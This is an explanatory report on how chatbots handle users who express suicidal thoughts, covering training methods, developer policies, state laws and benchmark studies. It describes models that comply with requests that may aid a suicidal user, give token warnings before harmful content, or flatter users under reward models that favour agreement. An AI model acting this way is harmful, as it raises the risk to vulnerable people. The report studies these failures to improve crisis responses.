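# How language models respond to users in distress, and how their helpfulness can be exploited

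## What does it mean for a language model to help someone in distress?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini let people exchange messages with a language model, and people write to them about homework, taxes, family quarrels and sometimes wanting to die. The companies did not build these general-purpose products as crisis services, but many people in crisis use them that way, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Developers also train the models to do what users ask, which can be the wrong way to respond to someone in crisis.

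In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot late one evening that she lost her job in the spring, that her family would be better off without her, and that most nights she hopes she won't wake up. The chatbot replies kindly. A few messages later, she changes the subject and asks it to write a short, breezy note asking a friend to take her cat permanently.

People give up cats because of allergies or landlords, so the request is ordinary on its own. But after what she has just written, it may mean she is putting her affairs in order.

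### The disclosure and the request

Her first message contains a disclosure that she has thoughts of suicide, but no request. She makes a request later, when she asks the model to produce something. Some people disclose and want only to be heard, while others ask for dangerous information without mentioning how they feel. Other users write about suicide because they are worried about someone else or are working on a novel. Anthropic has designed its automated detection to pick up both of these situations too, since support resources may be useful there.

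"Expressed distress" is the wider term, covering anything a user writes that signals emotional suffering or risk, openly or by implication. Much of it is hard to interpret. In a December 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic called users' intentions "often genuinely ambiguous", and it tests its models on separate sets of clearly concerning, harmless and ambiguous messages. A tester who saw only the note about the cat would put it in the harmless set. The note is worrying only because of the earlier message, so a model that judges each request by its wording alone will miss the problem.

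The woman disclosed suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending one's life. These range from passive wishes, such as hoping not to wake up, to active thoughts and a plan. Clinicians place intent, preparation and an attempt further along the same spectrum. If she is giving away the cat because she expects to die, she has moved from a passive wish to preparation within a few messages. Such movement is common enough that Saltz and Leibowicz warn against treating risk as a yes-or-no matter, since people can move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within one conversation. Her remark about her family also matters, because one psychological theory holds that feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from other people can together lead to a desire for suicide. A clinician who heard the remark could ask about earlier attempts or self-injury, the most reliable indicators of future risk,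 but most AI systems have no access to that history.

Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. People who self-injure are more likely to have suicidal thoughts, and often do, so companies tend to handle the two together, but the kind of help differs. For self-injury, dialectical behaviour therapy (a well-tested treatment that teaches people to manage intense emotion) offers other ways to get through moments of distress. For suicidal thoughts, a clinician may work with the person to write a safety plan that lists warning signs, coping strategies and whom to contact.

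### Four ways to answer

A supportive response to the woman's request would go back to what she said earlier. The model might tell her that it is still thinking about her earlier message, ask directly whether she is considering suicide, and encourage her to call a crisis line or contact someone who can be with her tonight. Crisis hotlines use a similar sequence, called Question, Persuade, Refer, and teach it to members of the public with no clinical background. The model can leave the note until after this. If she is just moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets, asking will have done little harm.

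A model can refuse to write the note but keep talking with her, which may be part of a good supportive response, or it can print a helpline number and close the subject. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation at such a moment may itself be harmful, and that a crisis number alone is not necessarily adequate support by clinical standards. The user may have told no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. One case cannot establish how common this is, but it shows why developers cannot assume that a user who is turned away will tell someone else.

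Harmful compliance means giving users what they ask for when doing so raises their risk of harm. Here the model writes the note well. The friend receives a cheerful message, agrees to take the cat, and has no reason to call her. A filter for dangerous information would not catch this, because the note contains none.

In a mixed response, the model says it is sorry she is struggling, gives her a helpline number, and then supplies the note. An evaluator who checks only for sympathy and a phone number would pass this answer, even though she still gets the note.

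### How developers make a chat model

The same underlying model can produce all four answers, and its training determines which are likely. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The resulting network can plausibly continue almost any document, but it has no settled tendency to help anyone. Given a despairing post, it may well continue with another despairing post, because many web pages continue that way.

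In the next stage of training, the network learns to imitate example conversations in which the assistant replies as the developer would like. People or other models write these conversations. Specialists can contribute at this stage or help check the results. For the work described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts and rated the safety of different models' answers.

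Examples alone cannot cover everything users will type, so developers add training on preferences. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The judge may be a person, or it may be another AI model applying written principles. A further network, the reward model, then learns to give every reply a score that matches the judges' choices. In the usual version, with scores r(A) and r(B) for the two replies, the probability that a judge prefers A is

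1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the chat model generates many replies, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score predicts which reply a judge would choose and does not measure what later happened to the person who received the reply.

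Safety training uses much the same methods with different examples and judgments. Developers reward the model, for example, for declining dangerous requests or pointing a suicidal user toward human help. Each company writes its own rules for this training. Anthropic defines an appropriate answer for Claude using both feedback from people and data that the company generates from its own idea of Claude's character, and in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations.

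Developers can add two more layers around the finished model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and it can include guidance on handling distress. A classifier is a separate model that scores messages for risk. When Anthropic's classifier detects possible suicidal ideation on Claude.ai, a banner shows ways to reach a person, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Another option, which OpenAI has used, is to move some sensitive conversations to a safer model.

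These layers do not always act together. A classifier could respond to the woman's disclosure by displaying a banner while the chat model writes the note to her friend. She would receive something very close to a mixed response, even though each component had worked as intended.

### Why user satisfaction is the usual yardstick

For most tasks, it is sensible to measure help by whether users get what they asked for and like it. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula can tell at once whether it works. Companies can collect such judgments cheaply and in huge numbers, through ratings, comparisons and whether people come back. Relying on users' judgment also respects them, since they normally know better than a software company what they need.

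The measure depends on people asking for what is good for them, which they may not do in a crisis. The woman would probably like the note and might thank the model for it. Asking her about suicide is the better answer, but she might find the question intrusive and give it a low rating or close the window. Ratings also miss the consequences that come later, outside the conversation. A paid judge comparing the two replies would choose the well-written note if the judge saw only her last request.

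Agreeing with a distressed user can please them and still harm them. A good therapist acknowledges a patient's pain but gently questions her belief that everyone would be better off without her. Saltz and Leibowicz write that reward models trained on human feedback tend to score agreeable replies higher, and that product teams may feel a conflict between a user's safety and company goals such as keeping the conversation going.

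Research that Anthropic published in June 2025 found that Claude pushed back against users' requests less than 10% of the time in coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied, and a low rate of pushback is not a fault in itself, since most such requests are harmless. The same research found that users' messages typically became more positive as conversations went on, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was not reinforcing negative patterns. This is reasonable evidence about the average conversation but weak evidence about a user like the woman in the example, who might well sound more cheerful once she had her note.

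Using an expert's verdict instead of the user's helps, but experts sometimes disagree. When clinicians scored model responses on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI, they reached the same conclusion 71 to 77% of the time. A developer who wanted to train the model toward the clinically correct answer would therefore have had to choose between conflicting clinical opinions in about a quarter of the judgments.

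### How many people this concerns

The most widely quoted estimates of scale come from the same OpenAI publication, dated October 27, 2025. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. This second figure is a share of messages rather than users, and it includes hints and passive wishes. The woman in the example never mentioned a plan, so she would probably not be counted in the 0.15%, though her first message might count toward the 0.05%.

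ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people a week. The number is large mainly because the user base is large. Suicidal thoughts are not rare in the general population. Alongside OpenAI's estimate, Platformer cited the finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That survey figure covers a whole year and a single age group, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 1.2 million figure also doesn't show whether chatbots make people more or less suicidal.

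OpenAI called the percentages an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially. They are uncertain mainly because the company is counting something rare with an imperfect detector. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users, or 0.15%, have written about planning or intent. A detector that finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would add about 1,000 false cases and raise the measured rate to 0.25%. Missed cases would lower the measured rate. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it published no error rates with the estimate, so outsiders cannot correct for either kind of error.

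The wording of the question also matters when an AI model does the counting. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) cautions researchers that requiring a model to name a problem in every conversation, without letting it answer that there is none, will overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong. OpenAI may not have made this error, but any count of distress depends on the definitions and instructions behind it. OpenAI expects to keep revising its own, so its future figures may not be comparable with those of 2025.

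In an early December 2026 briefing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, as Bloomberg reported and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed. At the much older 0.15% rate, that would be 1.8 million people a week. The rate may have changed, because ChatGPT has added some 400 million weekly users since the estimate, and they may differ from the earlier ones.

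## What are models told to do when a user expresses distress?

Developers who write rules for chatbots draw on the practice of therapists and crisis counsellors. If the woman in the earlier example told a counsellor that her family would be better off without her, the counsellor would acknowledge the remark, then ask whether she is thinking about suicide and whether she has a plan. Studies have generally found no sign that such questions plant the idea, though many people fear they do. The counsellor would stay with her and help her write a safety plan, which includes making it harder for her to reach anything she might use to harm herself. Clinicians call this means restriction. Last, the counsellor would connect her with further care, preferably through a "warm handoff", in which one provider introduces her directly to the next.

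The evidence for these steps is uneven. Saltz and Leibowicz describe dialectical behaviour therapy as one of the most rigorously supported ways to reduce both suicide attempts and self-injury, but it is a course of treatment that a counsellor can't deliver in one conversation. They also cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. The patients were adolescents with depression and anxiety, so the result may not carry over to adults in acute crisis. There is also support for restricting access to lethal means, teaching coping skills and helping people identify reasons for living. All of this evidence comes from help given by people, so a safety plan written with a chatbot may not work as well as one written with a clinician who will follow up.

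Clinicians are also poor at predicting who will die by suicide. Many structure their assessments with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives providers a common language for severity, but they cannot use it to predict what one patient will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. By his estimate, a service that intervenes with all hundred would include 96 or 97 people who would not have died by suicide in that period anyway.

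Sending the police can do those people much more harm than asking a kind question. Crisis lines sometimes call emergency services when they judge the danger imminent, and Saltz and Leibowicz heard that this "active rescue" is often fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized involuntarily. One person they consulted suggested treating chatbots as the equivalent of "gatekeepers", the laypeople who learn Question, Persuade, Refer. That role is more modest than an emergency service's or a therapist's, and it is roughly the one OpenAI and Anthropic have written into their rules.

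### OpenAI's rulebook

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 edition has two main passages on suicide and self-harm. One bans the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, a "root" rule that neither users nor companies building products on the model can override. The other explains how to support someone, a "user-level" default that users or those companies can change by explicitly asking for something else.

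Under the root rule, the model should also convey that the user is not alone and that people and resources can help, and it should always advise getting immediate help if the danger is imminent. All this applies even if the user has stated no intent, as long as the context strongly suggests a credible risk. OpenAI's example of an indirect sign is a remark that everyone might be better off if the speaker went away for good. The woman said almost the same thing about her family, so the rule would probably apply to her even if she never used the word "suicide".

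Under the user-level default, the model should acknowledge her feelings without judgment, explore what she is going through and offer crisis resources, ideally ones that suit her location. It should not diagnose her, recommend a particular treatment or pretend to know what she is experiencing, and it "should never change or quit the conversation". The model could drop the sympathetic tone if she asked, but on a plain reading she could not override the root-level instruction to tell her that help exists.

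OpenAI illustrates its rules with pairs of good and bad replies. In one, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item. The good reply expresses concern, points to help and leaves the shopping question unanswered. A reply that offers sympathy and then suggests shops counts as a violation. For a user who discloses suicidal thoughts, OpenAI rejects replies that give a disclaimer and then a hotline number, cheerfully remind the user that life has much to offer, or change the subject.

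The good replies acknowledge the user's pain and recommend help, but none asks whether the person is thinking about suicide or has a plan, an omission a crisis counsellor would notice. The phrase "If you're feeling like you might harm yourself" introduces advice and doesn't require an answer. Neither passage instructs the model to ask these questions or to work through a safety plan. One possible reason for OpenAI's caution is that a user who is asked directly might answer "yes, tonight," and a chatbot has no colleague nearby to turn to for help.

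OpenAI's guidance once had the model refuse to engage in these conversations, according to a Futurism report on a lawsuit over the death of a ChatGPT user. By May 2024, the company wanted the model to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, it listed suicide and self-harm among the "risky situations" that call for extra care. Lifting the refusal brought the rule closer to clinical practice, but it also removed one barrier against harmful answers, since a model that stays in the conversation has many more chances to say the wrong thing.

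The October 2025 edition added material on delusions and mania to the self-harm section, along with a new section on respecting "real-world ties", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies. The new section, also a root rule, says the model may not draw users into a relationship that undermines their desire for human company. For example, if a user talks of dropping all their friends, the model should not suggest relying on the chatbot instead. This rule has a clinical basis, because feeling connected to other people protects against suicide even in someone with serious risk factors.

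### The October 2026 reorganisation

A year later, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, while care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms.

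Firm boundaries are of little use with the harmless-looking note about the cat. Foreseeable consequences matter more, as does a new subsection on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's view of a user's intent. A model that followed the subsection would take her disclosure into account when interpreting the request.

Being faithful to the woman's intent complicates this, since she says she wants the note. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The same passage has the model consider how users might respond if they had a chance to think more deliberately, as with an angry email they might later regret sending. This supports raising the concern with her before writing anything. The passage is less helpful if she replies that she is fine and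 still wants the note.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of authority essentially unchanged. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they are little help with difficult cases. He also found that the newer edition's general approach to risk puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm as a purpose of root rules, which he considers a mistake.

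### What surrounds the model

The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its models did not yet fully match it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes other safeguards. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. Classifiers blocked replies that broke this safety training. OpenAI gave minors and logged-out users stricter protection, and blocked images of self-harm for everyone. It acknowledged that some harmful content had got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

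When users expressed suicidal intent, the model was supposed to direct them to professional help, including a crisis line or a helpline directory. GPT-5, then new, was also trained with safe completion, which lets a model give a partial or general answer when details would be unsafe.

OpenAI treated threats to other people differently. A small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, and it could ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Given what Saltz and Leibowicz heard about active rescue, there is a reasonable case for this policy, because some users would stop disclosing if they expected the police to come. But it is worse for the few who are in immediate danger and will not call anyone themselves.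 OpenAI said it was exploring a compromise, in which users could opt in to having ChatGPT contact a person they had chosen if their situation became severe.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour good judgment over strict rules in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values. They accept that clear rules work better where errors would have severe consequences or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. In other cases, they worry about what a model learns from following a rule when doing so does not serve the rule's purpose.

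Askell and colleagues argue that if Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even in unusual cases where this was not in the person's interest, Claude might come to see itself as the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person in front of it. That attitude could spread to other conversations. The argument depends on the empirical claim that narrow training often has broad effects on a model's behaviour, which they present as their current understanding.

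They also state that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. For the woman with the cat, Claude has to weigh concern for her wellbeing, which favours asking about suicide before writing the note, against respect for her autonomy, which favours writing it if she insists.

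The Future of Life Institute argued that an earlier version of Anthropic's approach left the intended behaviour unspecified whenever values conflicted. Askell and colleagues concede that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. An outsider can check a reply against OpenAI's ban on suggesting where to buy the item, but will find it harder to show that Claude weighed autonomy wrongly. But OpenAI's rules do not settle the case of the cat either, so its model would also have to use judgment.

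Anthropic's protocol on suicidal ideation is more specific. Claude should respond with empathy, refer the person to trained help and encourage contact with people they trust. It should remain supportive throughout, which Anthropic justifies with crisis intervention research on reducing isolation and making people feel heard. The instruction to refer is compatible with the constitution's warning about professional help, because that warning concerns emotional conversations in general and a referral rarely fails to serve someone with suicidal thoughts.

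Anthropic describes its automated detection as a feature of its own consumer app, so a chatbot that another company builds on Claude may not have it. The banner's helplines come through a partner, ThroughLine, and vary with the user's region. Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns it learns of in other ways, such as through reports from users or third parties. Staff then assess how specific and imminent the risk is, but the protocol doesn't set out what they may do next.

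### Where the companies differ

Google's public rules for Gemini call for a response that OpenAI's default forbids. In their review of company policies as of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz found that when Google's system rates a prompt as very likely to involve self-harm, Gemini is supposed to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
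|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must withhold | Anything that encourages or enables self-harm | Content that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm | Dangerous content, including self-harm |
| What depends on context | Whether an ordinary request is a sign of risk; the manner of support | Much of the reply, through Claude's judgment | How likely the system thinks it is that a prompt involves self-harm |
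| Minors | Separate principles for ages 13 to 17 | Users must be 18 or older | Parental controls for age 13 and under |
| Human help | Referral to helplines; no police referral for self-harm as of August 2025 | Referral to helplines; staff assess outside reports | Redirection to crisis resources |

The companies largely agree about what to withhold but differ more over minors. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) puts teenagers' safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals. OpenAI's models should take extra care with self-harm and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, encourage offline support, and urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line. OpenAI was also starting to estimate users' ages automatically. It planned to apply the teenage protections to anyone whose age was uncertain, so some adults would face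 tighter limits until they proved their age.

Anthropic does not need separate rules for teenagers in its app because it excludes them, but this works only if users are honest about their age or Anthropic detects that they are not. Saltz and Leibowicz note that minors can often misstate their age. They also ask whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should have the same protections. OpenAI's principles cover both ages.

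The companies differ less in how they connect users to human help than their documents suggest. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that referred suicide or self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a person, although some might send an imminent threat to human reviewers. Users receive a number or a link and must follow it up themselves, when they may be least able to act. The research on warm handoffs suggests that this is the weaker kind of referral.

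Other developers publish less. Meta offers a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, but lets the companies that use its models decide whether to block anything. Saltz and Leibowicz found no policy on the subject in the terms of use of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

Most of the large companies agree that users should have access to crisis resources. Beyond that, Saltz and Leibowicz list six matters on which the industry lacks alignment:

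- how to identify self-injury and suicidal thoughts or behaviour
- what an appropriate response is
- when and how to escalate to other systems or to human support
- how to make safeguards work across long, continuing exchanges
- how to measure safety and effectiveness over time
- how to protect privacy while reporting the results

Measurement is harder because companies disagree about what response is appropriate. A reply that gives a helpline number and then ends the conversation would pass under Google's rule and fail under OpenAI's. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote the primer for a March 2026 workshop of more than 50 people at OpenAI's New York offices. They attribute part of the problem to secrecy, saying that legal worries and competition discourage companies from sharing what they have learned.

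### What the law requires

Two American states require some of these practices by law. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. As enacted, the law requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details online. From July 2027, they must also submit annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that include the number of these referrals they issued. People injured by a violation can sue.

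New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and they must refer those users to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

Both laws were written for companion chatbots, so a company could argue that they don't cover a general-purpose one. Both require a referral, but neither requires a chatbot to ask about suicide, help write a safety plan or keep talking after the helpline notice appears.

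## How well do current models respond to people in crisis?

Current models seldom say anything dangerous to someone who openly discloses suicidal thoughts, and they usually answer kindly. They are less reliable at the practical parts of a supportive response, such as asking whether the person is suicidal, suggesting ways to reduce the distress, and naming a service that fits the situation. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers give several models the same kinds of test cases and score the replies.

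The most detailed benchmark, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Rein and colleagues did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Many earlier safety tests counted refusals, so a model could pass by turning a suicidal person away. *DistressBench* measured how much of the help a clinician wanted to see appeared in the reply.

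### How DistressBench scores a reply

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of every conversation. The conversations cover 23 categories, including suicide planning, grief, psychosis and the period after an attempt. The user sends a single message in 299 conversations and nearly always sends three in the other 419. The model under test writes all the replies, but only the last one counts towards its score.

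Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, which makes 6,901 in total. Clinicians gave every criterion a weight from 1 to 20, according to how much it mattered in that conversation. Three AI judges then decide whether the reply meets each criterion, with the majority prevailing, and the score is the share of the weight that the reply has earned:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

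Suppose a clinician wrote three criteria for judging a reply to the woman in the earlier example, who told a chatbot that she hopes she won't wake up. The reply should recognise that she may be thinking about suicide (weight 10), give her the number of a crisis line (weight 8) and avoid lecturing her (weight 2). A reply that expresses worry about what she wrote and gently suggests talking to a friend meets the first and third criteria, so it earns 12 points out of 20, or 60%.

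Rein and colleagues ran every model three times and averaged the results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%. Many of the differences are too small to matter. For instance, the test can't separate the seven models that scored between 71.2% and 73.6%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%, largely because it often failed to detect that the user was in crisis.

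The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%. The clinicians had the checklist in front of them and usually started from an AI draft, so this score shows that the criteria can be met but does not measure how well clinicians would reply without those aids. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 40.4%.

### Avoiding harm is the easier part

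Every criterion belongs to one of seven dimensions, and the models' results differ greatly between them.

| What the criteria ask for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No shaming, condescension or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognition of the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
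| De-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| A statement that the model is not a clinician or a substitute for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The median model earned less than half of the available weight on de-escalation, which requires a model to offer something, whereas it can satisfy the first two rows by leaving things out. Several models scored above 85% on compassion and below 50% on de-escalation, so their replies were often warm but gave the user little to do next.

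The very low figure for disclaimers is less worrying. An AI model drafted the checklists from a fixed menu of the seven dimensions, so most conversations got a disclaimer criterion whether or not a clinician would have added one. Clinicians gave these criteria only about 5% of the total weight. When Rein and colleagues removed them, no model's score rose by more than 3.9 percentage points and the ranking stayed the same.

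The models did no better when the danger was greater. They averaged 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm or suicide and 71.9% when the user was already acting, about the same as in less urgent conversations. They scored lowest on non-suicidal self-injury, at 62.8%.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) measured how often models give potentially harmful replies. Five models answered each of 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets three times, and an AI judge rated the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share of answers rated 1 ranged from 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast.

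These averages make the models look safer than they were, because 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. When the message concerned self-harm, Grok 4 Fast gave a harmful answer 17.5% of the time and Meta's Llama 4 Scout did so 4.8% of the time. GPT-5 nano's rate of harmful answers was below 1.2% in every category. It was the smallest model in its family, so its results suggest that safety training mattered more than size.

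Many of the worst answers were mixed responses that opened with a short warning. Arnaiz-Rodriguez considered these especially misleading because someone in crisis may take the warning as a sign of care.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

A model can fail to notice that a person is in danger, or notice and still leave out what they need. To measure the second failure, Rein and colleagues took only the replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis. They counted how many of these missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a particular service or suggesting a safety step, and called the result the recognition-action gap.

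Across all the models, 36,337 replies passed on recognition, but 12,824 of those (35.3%) missed a resource criterion. The strongest model missed a resource criterion in 15.9% of the conversations where it recognised the crisis. The invented reply to the woman also belongs in this group because it recognised the danger but didn't include a crisis line.

That reply did suggest turning to a friend, though, and most of the real ones also suggested human help. In a random sample of 200 conversations from the gap, Rein and colleagues found that 94.5% encouraged the user to seek some kind of human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route to human help at any point, and 8% offered none that was adequate for the risk. The 35.3% therefore mostly measures incomplete or generic guidance. If the sample is representative, models that had fully recognised a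 crisis left the user with no route to human help about 2% of the time.

The gap also leaves out replies that failed to recognise the crisis. Testing 25 models on 713 suitable conversations, three times each, produced 53,475 replies. The models recognised the crisis in 36,337 of these, but 12,824 of those replies didn't give all the specified resources. The remaining 23,513 did both, which is about 44% of all replies.

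A second benchmark points to the same weakness. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which was built at Spring Health, a mental health care company. One AI model plays a user with a given history and level of risk, and the chatbot being tested responds. Another AI model then answers up to 35 questions about the conversation and rates the chatbot on five dimensions: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and keeping to the limits of an AI.

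Rein and colleagues report that a study applying VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models found they did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding users to human care. The median score for resources in DistressBench is much higher, at 70.3%, but it isn't directly comparable because the two benchmarks measure different things. VERA-MH rates each dimension by the most serious fault, so a chatbot that gives a good helpline but doesn't encourage contact with a trusted person may get little credit. DistressBench gives partial credit for whatever the reply includes.

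Models also often fail to check whether a user is suicidal. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used an early version of VERA-MH to rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half of them, the AI judge found that the chatbot had not confirmed whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, and rated this as having high potential for harm. The judge was somewhat more lenient than clinicians on this dimension. It found only two conversations in which the chatbot shared information about possible suicide methods.

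None of OpenAI's example replies asks either, so a model trained to imitate them could follow its developer's guidance and still do badly on this part of VERA-MH.

The same omissions appear in earlier research. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers and found that chatbots generally did well on empathy and validation but did not assess risk unprompted. They often referred the user to a crisis service or a professional only after several messages. No chatbot in the review brought up limiting access to lethal means without being prompted.

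It isn't clear why models leave these things out. To investigate, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own deficient replies, each next to a reply that met the missing criterion. They first asked which message was better to send, then revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For about 85% of the lost weight, the models didn't choose the reply that met the criterion at first, but identified it correctly once they knew the criterion. For only about 4%, the models couldn't tell the two replies apart.

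In their written explanations, the models defended leaving out resources 39.4% of the time. A helpline number might be unwelcome in a particular conversation, and the experiment could not settle whether the model or the clinician was right. The style of the clinicians' replies may also have made the models less likely to choose them. When Rein and colleagues replaced those replies with suitable ones from another AI model, the tested models chose the replacements 34.0% of the time, up from 10.4%.

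### Hints and multi-turn conversations

Many people only hint at their distress, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez found that all five models handled such indirect messages poorly. The models were more likely to treat a worrying question as a neutral request for information and answer it without checking on the user. Yet models could label such messages as signs of a crisis when that was their only task, a gap similar to the one Rein and colleagues measured.

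Kelly and colleagues also found that chatbots performed worst when the risk was ambiguous or moderate. A test by Mpathic, a Seattle company that helps AI developers look for dangerous responses, suggests that this problem continued into 2026. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the test's 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported in May that the six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk appeared subtly or developed over a long conversation. GeekWire reported that in Mpathic's tests, which also covered eating disorders and misinformation, the models often recognised distress but didn't respond in a way a clinician would consider adequate.

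The conversations in DistressBench are shorter, but there too the models did worse when the user sent several messages, averaging 68.5% on multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on single messages. The multi-turn cases may have been harder, or their checklists more demanding, and Rein and colleagues don't conclude that models lose track of a crisis as a conversation continues.

The scoring rule may also have contributed. It counts only the last reply, so a model that gives a helpline number in its first reply and doesn't repeat it gets no credit. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the sample of 200, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. Someone who already has the number may not need it again, although a person whose distress is growing might.

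Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the safety of each reply separately, to find out when conversations went wrong. The clinicians agreed barely more often than chance would predict, so the researchers discarded the ratings. Three messages are also too few to show what happens over weeks of use. A later section covers the longer transcripts that accompany the benchmark.

These studies don't test cases like the note about the cat very well. Arnaiz-Rodriguez gave the models single messages with no history, which rules out such a case. VERA-MH could include one, since its simulated users talk at length and some are meant to be reluctant to disclose. But when clinicians rated how openly the user had disclosed in each of the 90 conversations, their ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Researchers therefore can't yet be sure that the simulation reproduces users who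 conceal their risk, who are the hardest for a chatbot to help.

### How far to trust the scores

An AI model wrote the first draft of nearly every checklist in DistressBench. Clinicians kept only 531 of the 4,613 drafted criteria word for word, rewrote the rest, added 1,731 of their own and replaced all the weights. The seven dimensions still came from the AI draft, so the checklists are probably a better guide to clinicians' judgment of each conversation than to which kinds of help matter in general.

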